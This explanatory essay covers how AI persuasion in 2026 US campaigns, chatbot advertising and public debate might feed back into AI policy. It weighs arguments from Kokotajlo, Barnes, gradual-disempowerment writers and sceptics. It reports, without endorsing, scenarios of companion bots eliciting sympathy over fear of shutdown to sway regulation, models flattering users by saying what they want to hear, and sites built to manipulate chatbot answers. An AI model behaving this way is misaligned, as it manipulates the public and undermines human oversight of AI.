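# Feedback loops between AI persuasion and public debate, including the debate about AI policy

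## What the feedback loop is and how AI is used to persuade

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe, want or do, through written messages, adverts or conversation. Much of it relies on large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and on related systems that generate images, voices and video. Political campaigns, companies and interest groups in the United States now use all of these. People disagree about how this use affects public debate over the years. Public debate is the talk, reporting and argument through which a society forms opinions on shared questions.

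Public debate includes more than deliberation, in which people weigh reasons and evidence before they decide, as a jury does. A week of attack adverts is part of public debate but involves little deliberation. AI could therefore add a great deal to public debate while adding nothing to deliberation, or even crowding it out.

### The loop

A feedback loop is a chain of causes that returns to its starting point. The one supposed here runs as follows:

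1. People with aims, such as candidates, companies and advocacy groups, use AI tools to write, target or hold persuasive conversations.
2. The tools change what people hear and how much of it they hear.
3. Beliefs shift, and so do habits of argument, such as which reasons people expect and whom they trust.
4. Officials and companies take the changed debate as evidence of what the public thinks, and AI models absorb it as training text or search results.
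5. Officials rewrite rules and companies redesign tools in response, and the next round starts from there.

In a hypothetical case, an electricity company wants a state legislature to drop a price cap. Its staff use a language model to write several hundred versions of the company's argument. They test these on small audiences and pay to circulate the ones that do best. The messages persuade some residents. Others keep their opinion but now believe that most of their neighbours disagree. Legislators see the letters and polls shift against the cap, so they drop it. The company's opponents then buy the same software for the next dispute. All this can happen even if nobody lies and no single message has much effect.

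A loop is reinforcing if each round enlarges the change and damping if each round shrinks it. A microphone held close to its own loudspeaker creates a reinforcing loop. The microphone picks up a faint hum, the speaker plays it back louder, the microphone picks up the louder hum, and within a second or two the hum becomes a squeal. A thermostat creates a damping loop by switching the heating off when the room gets too warm, so the temperature drifts back down.

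Moving the microphone a few metres away from the loudspeaker stops the squeal, although every part of the circuit is still in place. Whether a feedback loop amplifies a change or lets it die out depends on how much of the change returns after each round, which a diagram of the loop doesn't show. If each round returns 110% of the change that went in, the change grows to about 2.6 times its original size after ten rounds, but if each round returns half, it shrinks to about a thousandth.

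The main views differ on which links in the chain will hold. People who think AI persuasion could weaken public debate expect all of them to hold, so that officials write rules, including the rules for AI, in response to opinions that AI tools helped produce. Sceptics expect the chain to break before beliefs change, because people ignore most political messages and rival campaigns offset one another. A more hopeful group expects the loop to carry better information. The American Prospect, for example, pointed to legislators who use AI to gather constituents' views, and to research suggesting that AI can match or beat humans at helping people find common ground.

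### Campaign use in the 2026 US elections

People with aims already use these tools, most visibly in adverts. The Wesleyan Media Project reported in *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) that it had found 33 political adverts made or altered with AI by May 2026 and 164 by early September. Its final estimate was that at least $187 million was spent on such adverts, more than 90% of it in support of Republican candidates, according to NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. UA.News, in *More than $187 million spent on AI political ads in the US*, gave the number of adverts as nearly 300. For the whole 2024 cycle, the project had identified less than $50,000 in spending on such adverts, according to IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026).

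The dollar figure estimates what sponsors paid to show the adverts, not what they paid for the AI, and it includes adverts in which AI enhanced only part of the film. AI appeals to campaigns partly because it is cheap. The advert maker Fred Davis, whom IBTimes UK cited, said that a scene that once cost $2 million to film now costs about $200,000 to generate. The total is an undercount because the Wesleyan researchers find adverts through disclaimers, news reports and their own viewing, so they miss those in which the AI is neither labelled nor obvious. In September, 69% of the adverts they had found carried no disclaimer. Some of the jump since 2024 may come from researchers looking more closely, but that could hardly explain a rise of more than three-thousandfold.

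Political consultants now routinely use AI at work. *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2026) reports a March survey of 213 members of the American Association of Political Consultants, the trade body that commissioned it. 83% used AI for work at least weekly, up from 59% a year earlier, and 57% used it daily, up from 34%. Daily use was higher among Republicans (64%) than Democrats (49%). But much of this work never reaches voters. Members most valued AI for internal tasks, such as drafting proposals and summarising research, and only 11% said it was a core part of the services their firms delivered to clients. The usage figures therefore do not measure how much AI persuasion the public encounters.

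Text-message conversations come closer to that. A campaign loads its speeches, press releases and website into a vendor's system. A human usually writes the first text, and an AI agent takes over if the voter answers. The campaign chooses whether the agent just asks what the voter cares about or argues for the candidate. *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, from CBS News, described how one vendor, Convos, then scores each voter from 0 (despises the candidate) to 100 (ready to work for the campaign). The campaign receives the scores and can also receive full transcripts.

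The market is young. Convos worked with 10 campaigns in 2025, aimed for more than 100 in 2026, and had roughly half that number by July, according to KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026). The Hindustan Times reported that Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, paid $170,000 to Daisychain, a company with a similar product.

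Most recipients never answer the texts. Vector Political, a Democratic firm, told CBS News that it had sent over 3 million texts and held over 35,000 conversations, a little more than one for every hundred texts. A House campaign in West Virginia sent 23,000 texts and got about 400 exchanges. Vector says 10% to 20% of the people who reply stay for at least an hour, far longer than a canvasser can expect on a doorstep. Vector's figures are its own claims, and it has a product to sell. Neither the number of conversations nor their length shows whether anybody changed their mind.

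Some people in the industry refuse to use generative AI to talk to voters. Josh Justice, who runs the texting platform Peerly, told KERA News that he did not think it was ethical, and that a disclaimer would help but would defeat the purpose. North Dakota and California require campaigns to identify a virtual assistant in the first message, but most states have no such rule.

### How campaigns and chatbots take in the debate

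AI also carries information from voters back to campaigns. Swing Left (2025), a group that organises volunteers for Democratic candidates, launched a programme called Ground Truth after 25 pilot canvasses in 14 competitive districts. Volunteers hold conversations of 10 to 15 minutes at the door and record what people say in their own words. Software searches the notes for recurring frustrations and hopes. Swing Left shares the results with campaigns and state parties so they can adjust their messages. One supporter, Maeve Ward of the firm Grow Progress, called it a "continuous feedback loop".

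Ward meant this as a compliment, and it may be deserved. Swing Left says that about one in four voters its data marked as Republican voiced concern about Donald Trump, openness to Democrats or agreement with progressive priorities. A campaign that canvassed only likely Democrats would never have met them. A human still asks the questions here, but a campaign that reads only the summary can't easily see what the software left out.

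Other tools poll AI agents instead of voters. Axios, in *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026), reported that Republicans use Aaru, a company whose platform builds pools of AI agents to stand in for groups of voters and asks them about candidates and issues. If the models behind these agents learned from a debate already full of AI-written messages, a campaign could end up studying answers that repeat its own side's messages.

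Chatbots are another channel for persuasion, because voters now ask them about candidates. The Hindustan Times reported that, according to the consultants' association, at least 38% of voters had learned something about the election from an AI-written search summary. Campaigns have responded by building websites that AI agents can read easily. Even adding to a candidate's entry on Ballotpedia, an online encyclopaedia of elections, can change what chatbots tell people. The security firm VisionHeight found dozens of websites, apparently written by AI, that posed as local newspapers to get chatbots to give favourable answers about certain congressional candidates.

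### Reactions that damp the loop

Voters have noticed some of this and dislike it. *40% of voters say they've been fooled by AI ads this campaign* (Scripps News, 2026) reports a survey of 1,000 registered voters in which more than four in ten said they had believed something in a political advert was real and later learned that AI had made it. More than three-quarters wanted rules, with almost no difference between the parties. About 30 states already have some law on deepfakes in campaign adverts, though not all of them require a disclaimer. James Talarico, a Democratic Senate candidate in Texas targeted by several AI-made attacks, began ending his own adverts with the line "Made by humans, not A.I."

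A labelling rule could work like the thermostat if labels make AI adverts less effective and so less attractive to campaigns. There is some evidence that labels make adverts less effective. The foundation of the consultants' association made two versions of an advert for an invented mayoral candidate, one with an AI-generated voice and facial expressions and one without, and showed each with and without a disclaimer. Campaigns & Elections reported in *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds* that approval dropped sharply when the disclaimer appeared, even on the advert that contained no AI. The association has an interest in this result, since its members would have to label their adverts, and its director of advocacy presented it as a warning to lawmakers. Many viewers also missed the disclaimer when it was in small type. Labels can reduce the effect of only the adverts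 that carry them, and in October that was 27% of those the Wesleyan researchers had found.

### Selling by chatbot

Companies have commercial reasons to develop the same techniques. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes an experiment in which people chose among displayed products. The researchers had randomly selected one in five products to be sponsored, so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored one about 20% of the time. When a chatbot argued for the sponsored products, 61.2% of participants chose one. The figure was about 27% when the chatbot only gave them better placement, and about 22% with sponsored placement in search results. So most of the effect came from the chatbot's arguments. Telling participants in advance that the chatbot would promote certain products, and labelling those products, lowered the 61.2% figure only to 55.5%.

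Companies say that advertising in their chatbots does not yet take that form. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that adverts in ChatGPT reached an annualised run rate of $1 billion within 200 days of launch, with tens of thousands of advertisers. A run rate projects recent sales over a full year, and an analyst quoted in MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) thought OpenAI would miss its target of $2.5 billion for 2026. OpenAI states in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that adverts do not change the chatbot's answers. If so, this is ordinary advertising in a new place, and the experiment measured something stronger. That difference depends on the policy of a company whose advertising income is growing.

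### Why debate about AI policy is a special case

AI is both the subject of the AI policy debate and a tool people use in it, so the outcome can change how later debates are conducted. The outcome of a debate over farm subsidies doesn't change the software campaigners use. But a law that makes chatbots identify themselves, or limits what they may do with a voter's data, changes what each side can use the next time AI policy is debated.

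The West Virginia campaign with the 400 text exchanges is Ace Parsi's. Parsi, a Democrat, calls himself "personally pretty against AI" and has drafted a proposal to block new data centres that lack local consent. He told CBS News that using chatbots to text voters was probably the most complicated decision of his campaign. He used them because they let him hear from more people, and then telephoned everyone who had objected to them.

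People who use AI to argue about AI policy are using products whose makers have a stake in the outcome. In the AAPC survey, 74% of consultants used OpenAI's ChatGPT, 51% used Google's Gemini and 42% used Anthropic's Claude, up from 10% a year earlier. The journalists Birnbaum and Allison found that AI was an issue, a campaign tool and a source of money in the 2026 elections, with industry figures and Anthropic funding rival political groups. None of this shows that the models slant what they write about AI policy, and a campaigner for strict rules can draft a leaflet with ChatGPT as easily as an opponent can.

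## The case that AI persuasion could weaken public debate and control over AI

The worry needs more than persuasive chatbots. A chatbot could win every argument and still leave public debate much as it was, if its listeners soon drifted back to their old opinions or then talked to an equally good chatbot from the other side. To conclude that a democracy could gradually lose control over AI in this way, one has to accept something like these six premises:

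1. AI can change what people believe, or how they argue, at a low cost per person. Randomised experiments can test this, as long as the researchers go back to the same people months later.
2. People use it widely enough, deliberately or not, to reach much of the public. The evidence would come from sales and spending records, and from counts of how many people talk to AI about public questions and for how long.
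3. The effects build up faster than forgetting, rival campaigns, fact-checking and public distrust undo them. An experiment on one conversation cannot show this. Researchers would have to follow whole populations for years, or at least expose the same people to both sides many times.
4. The build-up makes debate worse, so that an argument's success depends more on who has the best tools and less on the evidence. This needs a separate measure of accuracy, because people who change their minds after learning something true are a sign of healthy debate.
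5. Officials act on the changed debate when they write rules, including the rules for AI. Voting records, interviews with legislators and experiments that vary what officials hear could all bear on this.
6. The resulting rules give AI persuasion more room, or weaken the checks on it. Only the record of actual laws and company policies can establish that, and the record is still short.

The first four premises could apply to debate on any subject, while the last two concern AI policy and complete the feedback loop. If all six hold, each round of the loop leaves the public a little less able to judge the next, and the rules for AI get harder to correct. Few writers defend all six premises at equal length.

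### Early versions, 2020 to 2023

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, made an early version of this case in *Persuasion Tools* (2020), a blog post he labelled as speculation. He listed tools that already existed in weak form, including software that tests messages on different groups, feeds that select what people see, and chatbots. He also imagined a "coach" that follows a conversation and advises one party on what to say next. He expected such tools to improve faster than people's defences, mainly because they benefit from rapid progress in AI and in the use of large data sets. Another of his reasons was faster feedback, since software can learn from millions of conversations as they happen, while earlier propagandists had to rely on late and noisy signs of success.

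He expected slow progress, better defences and a modest decline in how well society reasons rather than mass delusion, and he thought that was bad enough. In his view, even a tool that made a group's ideas spread 10% faster would be a big deal, and such an advantage compounds in a reinforcing loop.

In Kokotajlo's account, commitment to ideologies builds up as groups use the tools to recruit outsiders and keep their own members loyal. The balance between groups might not change if their tools were equally good, but he expected fewer and stronger ideologies because large groups have more money and data to build tools with, and the tools improve with use. A society with fewer and stronger ideologies would be slower to notice and solve problems with AI, and the last chance to solve them might pass without anyone noticing. He gave a 5% chance that this problem matters more than AI alignment,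 the task of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

The post is weakest on whether debate would get worse. Kokotajlo considered whether true claims would win more often if every side had argument-writing software. He thought this unlikely because, in his view, two decades of internet use had not had that effect. His reasoning rests on an impression of the internet's effects that some people don't share.

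In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Beth Barnes (2021) gave a more technical reason to expect persuasive AI. Machine learning improves a system by scoring its attempts, so it works best where scoring is quick and cheap. An attempt at persuasion can be scored by having a person chat with the system for ten minutes and then report an opinion, whereas a plan for running a company takes months or years to score. Barnes, who drew heavily on ideas from the researcher Carl Shulman, calculated that $100 million would buy 30 million ten-minute chats at $20 an hour.

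Correct explanation is also harder to score than persuasion, because anyone can say whether an explanation convinced them, but it takes an expert to say whether it was right. Developers who train a model on customers' approval may therefore unintentionally produce one that persuades people by telling them what they want to hear. Many buyers also want persuasive models. Barnes pointed to digital advertising (worth roughly $400 billion in 2020), state propaganda (which she very roughly estimated at tens of billions of dollars) and ideological groups.

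She also gave reasons for doubt. People who were easy to manipulate would have fared badly during human evolution, so there are probably few simple tricks left to find. Canvassing and propaganda mostly have small effects. What people say straight after a conversation is a poor predictor of what they will believe or do later. But human persuaders have little time for each person. A spouse or close friend probably influences someone's views far more than an advert does, and a chatbot could spend as many hours with each person as a spouse does.

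Barnes gave a 30% chance that a "companion bot" with about the influence of a charismatic, opinionated partner would be technically possible early enough to matter, meaning at least a year before AI could carry out long-term strategic plans. She gave a 15% chance to a much stronger system, one that half of the people who talked to it would trust above all other sources for days afterward. She called these numbers "very made-up" and judged the whole problem perhaps ten times smaller than the standard risk of misaligned AI seizing power.

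Experiments have since supported a milder claim than either. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers, though most of its effect had faded when participants were questioned again months later.

Barnes also described how AI persuasion could affect AI regulation. In her pessimistic scenario, companies facing unwelcome regulation use their companion bots to sway the public, and users come to feel sorry for a companion that seems afraid of modification or shutdown. She thought there was probably a "point of no return", after which whoever controls the persuasive systems can also take over any scheme for checking whether AI is truthful. But her argument also allows that trustworthy AI filters will protect people who adopt them before persuasion becomes powerful.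 So the premise that rules and checks get weaker depends partly on which technology arrives first.

AI persuasion may be dangerous even without companions. In a comment under Barnes's post, Kokotajlo described a more mundane world where AI makes censorship a hundred times cheaper and doubles the effect of ordinary propaganda. He thought this would be dangerous enough, because ideologies whose supporters had the latest tools would spread and displace those whose supporters didn't.

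*Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) widens the definition of AI persuasion to include any process by which an AI system alters its users' beliefs, whether or not anybody intended it. For example, Google asked the engineer Blake Lemoine to check whether its chatbot LaMDA used discriminatory language, and he came to believe that it was sentient, which Google had never wanted. Under this definition, AI persuasion can reach much of the public without any campaign, because many people use chatbots.

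Burtell and Woodside also explained how a small effect might grow. People tend to conform to what they think others believe, and AI makes astroturfing (paid advocacy that poses as spontaneous support) much cheaper. Automated accounts that convince nobody by argument could still move opinion by making a view look popular. But Burtell and Woodside did not know whether people also conform to a machine in a private conversation. They thought that distrust of new technology and AI's lack of first-hand experience might make it less persuasive than a human.

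On their account, regulation could help or hurt. Persuasive power will shift towards those with AI expertise, money and data, but banning commercial persuasion tools might shift it towards governments and criminals instead. This complicates the last premise, since even strict rules could expose the public to worse persuaders.

### Government as a cycle

These early works give little detail about how government would go wrong. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, provides much of it. The draft describes government as a cycle of three stages. In the input stage, citizens vote, protest, sue, petition and comment. In the processing stage, legislatures, courts and agencies turn this input into decisions. In the feedback stage, they publish the decisions and the reasons for them, which people can then contest.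 The cycle works if input affects decisions and if people understand the decisions well enough to respond. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell are among the draft's many co-authors, who do not necessarily endorse every claim.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe seven ways in which AI could disrupt the cycle:

| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Where it strikes | Would better alignment help? |
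|---|---|---|---|
| Belief homogenisation | Many people rely on a few similar models, so the range of arguments in circulation narrows | Public beliefs and discussion | Current alignment methods cause it |
| Belief reinforcement | Assistants that remember and please their users harden the views those users already hold | Public beliefs and discussion | Current methods cause it, but less flattering models would reduce it |
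| Congested bureaucracy | AI-written submissions exceed what officials can read | Processing | No |
| Epistemic flood | Plausible content costs far less to produce than to check and correct | Processing | Only at the margin |
| Unauditable authority | AI shapes decisions, and nobody can reliably reconstruct the reasons | Accountability and authority | Partly |
| Normative centralisation | A government that buys a model takes on its developer's values too | Accountability and authority | Current methods cause it |
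| Power concentration | Institutions need citizens less and so have less reason to answer to them | All stages | No |

According to the draft, a perfectly honest and helpful model that assists every citizen who wants to file a complaint can still produce more complaints than an office can read. Many AI researchers hope that alignment will prevent most social harm, but it concerns each answer a model gives, and this harm comes from the number of answers. People can cause the same problem without advanced tools. After the 2020 US election, activists sent so many public-records requests to local election offices that Maricopa County, Arizona, had to move staff away from running elections. AI makes it easier to do this anywhere.

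Other failures come from alignment itself. Training models to avoid offensive or risky answers also narrows the range of ideas they express. When many people draft speeches, letters and briefings with similar models, that narrower range enters public debate. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues expect this to influence how people frame an issue, including what they think the problem is and which solutions seem reasonable. They do not expect it to convert a population to one ideology, since decades of research have found that the media's direct persuasive effect is usually modest. A chatbot's slant is harder to challenge than a newspaper's, which rivals can attack in public, because it appears in millions of private conversations where nobody else can see it or object.

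According to the draft, AI assistants will reinforce people's beliefs only if they replace or supplement sources that used to expose people to disagreement, memory and personalisation are common, and companies gain more by keeping users than by correcting them. The draft acknowledges that earlier fears of online "filter bubbles" were exaggerated, which is a reason to be cautious about this prediction too.

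Homogenisation and reinforcement can happen together if people use the same phrases to defend increasingly different beliefs. This combination is hard to test. Unless researchers measure wording and beliefs separately, they can interpret less variety as homogenisation and more variety as reinforcement, so no result will count against the theory.

According to the draft, all seven failures are already visible to some degree. Much of its evidence comes from studies of individual users or models and from accounts of single incidents, such as the 2024 robocalls that used a fake Joe Biden voice and reached an estimated 25,000 New Hampshire voters. This evidence shows that the parts of the mechanism exist, but not how large their combined effect on government is. The draft calls for simulations of entire institutions to find that out.

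### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) warn of a slower and broader process in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that people keep economies, cultures and states roughly in line with human interests partly through deliberate choices, such as how they vote and what they buy, and partly because these systems need people. Employers have to offer terms that workers will accept, and states have to keep the cooperation of the citizens who pay taxes and serve in the army. As AI takes over work and thinking, these systems need people less, and votes and purchases also lose some of their force.

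Kulveit and colleagues argue that culture could drift because AI changes which ideas survive. Until now, ideas have spread only through people, so ideas that badly harmed the people who held them were at a disadvantage. If AI systems write, choose and pass on a large share of what people read, an idea can spread without doing people much good. The change may also come too fast for society to develop what Kulveit and colleagues call antibodies, the habits of suspicion that people learn after repeated exposure to a kind of manipulation.

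Political drift happens because the state needs its citizens less. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues compare such a state to oil-rich states, which tend to be less accountable because they can raise money without broad taxation. The economic and political changes can then reinforce each other. Kulveit and colleagues describe companies that use their economic power to influence policy and public opinion, which leads to policies that give them still more economic power.

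Gradual disempowerment is in tension with the persuasion loop, although people often mention the two together. The loop depends on officials listening to the public, because otherwise nobody would gain much by persuading it. Gradual disempowerment predicts that officials will have less and less reason to listen. Both can be true if the loop comes first. Public opinion might strongly influence the first important AI laws, and those laws might then help determine how much public opinion counts later. Anyone who uses both arguments has to say which period each one describes.

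### Many users or a few suppliers

The six premises leave open who, if anyone, ends up with more power. In one version of the worry, nobody does, and the harm comes from many people and groups using AI at once, each for a sensible reason. An advocacy group that sends more comments than its rivals is more likely to get attention, so every group sends more, and officials can't give any of them proper attention. A student, a journalist and a councillor each save an hour by asking a chatbot to summarise a dispute, then argue from similar summaries. The effect may also reach people who never use AI. *Belief offloading*, or relying on AI to form one's beliefs, can influence whole social networks even if most of their members don't do it, according to *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026).

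In the other version, power passes to the companies that build the systems. Burtell and Woodside had already warned that if machines held most of society's persuasive power, human beliefs might come to depend on the very small group of people who run them. In the discussion section of their study, Hackenburg and colleagues noted that influence might flow to whoever can best afford the strongest AI, such as large companies, political campaigns and states. Equal access would solve that problem, but they argued that suppliers could still tilt a contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

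Suppose both sides in a referendum use the same model, which shifts the average listener five points towards the side it argues for, on a 0–100 scale of agreement. If the two sides reach the same people equally often, the shifts roughly cancel. But if the model argues less well for one side and shifts listeners only four points towards it, the other side gains a point each time the public hears both. More conversations on both sides would not remove this advantage, and may increase it if the effects add up. Contrary to what sceptics expect, the rival campaigns would not fully offset one another, because both would be using a supplier's model that argues better for one side.

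The supplier need not intend any of this, since a safety policy that makes an AI model refuse certain arguments, or hedge them heavily, would have the same effect. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) contains a mathematical model in which values can converge because users influence one another, or because values set by the developer pull everyone towards the same centre. The second mechanism works even where users have little influence on each other. The mathematical model shows that the two mechanisms are distinct, but not how strong either is in the real world.

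The obvious objection to the supplier argument is that campaigners can switch to a competing model if they notice that theirs produces weak arguments for their side. In the consultants' survey, many firms already used several models. Campaigners can also use open-weight models, which anyone with enough computing power can download, run and modify. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues accept that open-weight models are a real counterweight, especially for governments that don't want a foreign developer's values. But they add that a few firms still control the chip supply, most buyers stick with the default product, and whoever modifies a model must still decide whose values to put in.

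Competition protects users less if all the suppliers lean the same way. There is no special reason to expect this on most subjects, but AI regulation is the most likely exception because every developer has a commercial stake in it. Those stakes still seem to differ, since Anthropic and other industry figures funded rival political groups in 2026. Auditors can test for a shared tilt by asking each model to argue both sides of a bill and comparing the results. The many-users version is harder to check because the harm can occur without any single model or company behaving badly.

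The two versions also call for different remedies. More suppliers would leave each with less power, but would not reduce the large number of submissions. If agencies hired an AI company to filter submissions, they would have less to read, but the company would help decide which citizens they heard from. Hackenburg and colleagues add that cheap persuasion could help small charities and grassroots groups compete with richer rivals, which would spread influence more widely. A company with a highly persuasive model would also still have to get people to talk to the model.

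### Which premises the conclusion depends on

The argument depends on all six of its premises being true. If each had an 80% chance of being true and they were unrelated, the chance that all were true would be about 26%. If they were always either all true or all false, it would be 80%. The real premises are partly related. For example, evidence that AI persuades well makes wide use more likely, because effective tools attract buyers. Wide use is weaker evidence that AI persuades well, because campaigns have long spent heavily on adverts with small effects. Whether effects build up is largely separate from how strong they are, since small effects can accumulate if one side is always ahead and large ones can cancel out between rivals.

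Even if some premises were false, there would still be reason to worry. If AI turned out to be bad at persuasion, the arguments of Kokotajlo and Barnes would be much weaker, but submissions could still overwhelm officials without persuading anyone. If officials ignored public debate, AI might damage the debate without weakening control over AI by this route. If new rules restrained AI persuasion, the damage would be temporary or would at least stop growing.

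The premise that AI makes debate worse also doesn't follow from AI being highly persuasive. An AI that changed many minds by giving people accurate information they lacked would satisfy the first three premises and improve public debate. Hackenburg and colleagues found little sign that their participants could tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, so whether persuasion improves debate depends mostly on the people who build and deploy the models. Stronger persuasion increases the effect of their choices, whether good or bad.

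Every version of the argument assumes that the effects build up faster than other forces counteract them. If people forget, rivals answer, agencies redesign their procedures and voters punish campaigns they distrust, all quickly enough, then each round starts from about the same place as the last. This applies to floods of comments as much as to persuasion. The early writers offer less evidence for this assumption than for their others. Kokotajlo expected defences to improve but fall somewhat behind, and he gave reasons, but he measured neither the progress of persuasion nor that of the defences.

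Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the gradual disempowerment account includes only feedback that makes the risks worse, and that it shows a society sliding towards disaster with no serious opposition. Historically, people have reinterpreted new technologies, organised against them and changed how they developed. The early reactions to AI adverts, such as the demand for labels and the candidate who advertises that humans made his adverts, are small examples of this.

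A related objection is that societies will adapt as they did to the printing press and the internet. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues reply that institutions may now have years to adapt instead of decades, and that the damage may reduce their ability to adapt at all. The point about speed is good, but the second point is conditional, as the draft acknowledges. It cannot settle the matter because it assumes the damage has already gone far enough to prevent institutions from adapting.

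Jedlička's objection also has limits. Opposition to AI exists, but it may not be strong enough, and opponents now organise in the same public debate, often with the same tools. He thinks resistance could divert or reverse the gradual trends, but also that the expectation of powerful AI could itself set off social conflict, with sudden changes that a model of slow drift would miss.

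## The case that mass persuasion will stay weak

Sceptics doubt that the loop changes people's beliefs, because most attempts to change political views fail. Felix Simon, who studies AI and news at the University of Oxford, grants in *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy* that chatbots can change opinions. In experiments, they have made people less inclined to believe conspiracy theories and less worried about the HPV vaccine. But he thinks AI isn't close to swinging an election. He worries more that people will lose trust in governments, parties and news media as these institutions adopt AI.

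Simon and Altay (2025) set out the sceptical argument at length in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, part of which had already appeared in *Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023). They accept that mass persuasion is possible. For example, people quickly accepted that Russia had invaded Ukraine in 2022 because the sources they trusted agreed that it had. Campaign messages rarely have that kind of agreement behind them.

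### Obstacles between a message and a vote

A message has no effect until someone notices it. AI makes messages cheaper to write, but campaigns still have to pay to show them, and voters already see more political material than they can take in. The low reply rates to campaign texts fit this.

Getting attention is less of an obstacle for chatbots that people choose to consult. Simon and Altay cited a 2025 survey in which only 7% of people used AI for news, but AI-written search summaries have since reached many US voters who never answer a campaign's texts.

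People also discount sources they distrust. In one study that Simon and Altay cite, repeating Donald Trump's false statements made Republicans more likely to believe them and Democrats less likely. Only 27% of people in a 2024 survey trusted generative AI for political news. Distrust protects people only if they know who the source is, and the websites that posed as local newspapers were an attempt to hide that. Simon and Altay reply that most people get their news from a few familiar outlets, which would lose their audience if rivals caught them using AI to mislead.

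Correcting a voter's false belief may not change their vote. Party loyalty often forms early in life and affects how people interpret later information. Fact-checks reliably reduce false beliefs but barely affect how people feel about a candidate. Simon and Altay extend this argument to AI companions, which Barnes thought might become as influential as a spouse. They cite research finding that people mostly choose partners who already agree with them, and say there is little evidence that partners change each other's political views through argument. But couples who agree from the start have little to argue about, so this is weak evidence about an AI companion that starts out disagreeing with its user.

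Finally, sceptics point out that misleading content was free and plentiful long before AI, yet most people saw very little of it. Most of it was consumed by a small group of strong partisans and people who distrust institutions, who sought it out. Simon, Altay and Mercier argue that producing more won't create more demand. They estimate that to shift the balance from reliable news to misinformation, AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as it increases that of reliable news.

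The 2024 elections went roughly as sceptics of AI persuasion expected. The Alan Turing Institute found 16 viral cases of AI-enabled disinformation in the UK general election, and Meta said that AI generated less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers dealt with during that year's major elections. In *Countdown to the Midterms*, Linzer and Harper (2025) agree that the feared catastrophe did not happen, but warn against mistaking this for stability. Simon and Altay reasoned that AI can't have had much effect in 2024 if campaigns rarely used it to persuade, but that reasoning no longer applies after the heavy spending on AI adverts in 2026. The supply argument is also mainly about falsehoods, but a campaign can mislead people, or simply persuade them, with well-chosen facts.

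### Field experiments on campaign contact

Much of the sceptics' confidence comes from research on campaigns before generative AI. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 existing field experiments with nine of their own. In most of these, a real campaign contacted a randomly chosen group of voters by post, phone, advert or visit, and researchers compared their choices with those of similar voters whom the campaign had not tried to persuade. The existing studies gave these average effects:

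| Type of vote and timing | Average effect, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Primary election | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measure | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

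Their best guess was that campaign contact in the last two months of a general election wins over about one voter in 800. They thought the evidence could support one in 175 at most.

Few of the existing studies measured the effect of face-to-face conversation precisely, so Kalla and Broockman worked with Working America, which canvasses door to door. It first recruited voters to online surveys on many subjects, so that they would not connect the questions with the later visit. Canvassers then gave some of these voters a persuasive message and others an unrelated one. In the experiments that measured opinion during the last two months of the 2016 campaign, the average effect was again about zero.

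The canvassers were able to persuade voters in some campaigns. In Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic primary for mayor, they raised support for their candidate by about 11 points. In late August 2016, they raised support for the Democratic Senate candidate in Ohio by about 6 points, but that gain had vanished by election day. Similar canvassing in the autumn had no measurable effect on the Senate race. In an earlier study, television adverts for Rick Perry, a candidate for governor of Texas, raised his support by about 5 points, but the gain disappeared within a week.

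Opposing campaigns couldn't have cancelled these effects by replying only to the voters in the experiment, because they didn't know who those voters were. Kalla and Broockman think opponents matter because, by the autumn, voters have heard both sides in the news and kept the information they care about. They think the party label settles most of what voters are still unsure about, so another visit adds little.

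If this explanation is right, the near-zero result may not apply to debates about AI law. Ballot measures have no party label, and campaigns moved votes on them by about 3 points even close to the election. For now, AI policy seems more like a ballot measure than a presidential race. In the Scripps News survey, for instance, Republicans and Democrats were almost equally in favour of rules for AI adverts.

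Another reply is that a chatbot, unlike an advert, can answer each objection and keep talking for an hour. In experiments, chatbots have out-persuaded human canvassers, at least at first. But Working America's canvassers also held conversations, and close to a general election these usually failed to persuade people. A chatbot would need some further advantage, such as more time or better information, to do better.

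### Cambridge Analytica and targeting

Much of the fear of digital persuasion goes back to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy notorious for microtargeting, the use of personal data to send people messages designed for them. Many people believed it had helped decide the 2016 US presidential election and the UK's referendum on leaving the European Union. Critics at the time called its campaigns little more than marketing hype, and Simon writes that later research has largely debunked the claims made for microtargeting. That research is mostly about microtargeting in general, so it makes the company's supposed influence implausible but doesn't measure the effect of the company's adverts in 2016.

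Simon and Altay describe several reasons why tailoring messages to individual voters works less well than expected. Data on voters is often patchy or out of date, people dislike messages that seem to use too much personal information, and the added benefit shrinks after a campaign has targeted a few traits. Generative AI removes the cost of writing a separate message for each person, but this may not help much. In one experiment, messages written by GPT-4 were persuasive, but those tailored to the reader were no more persuasive than generic ones.

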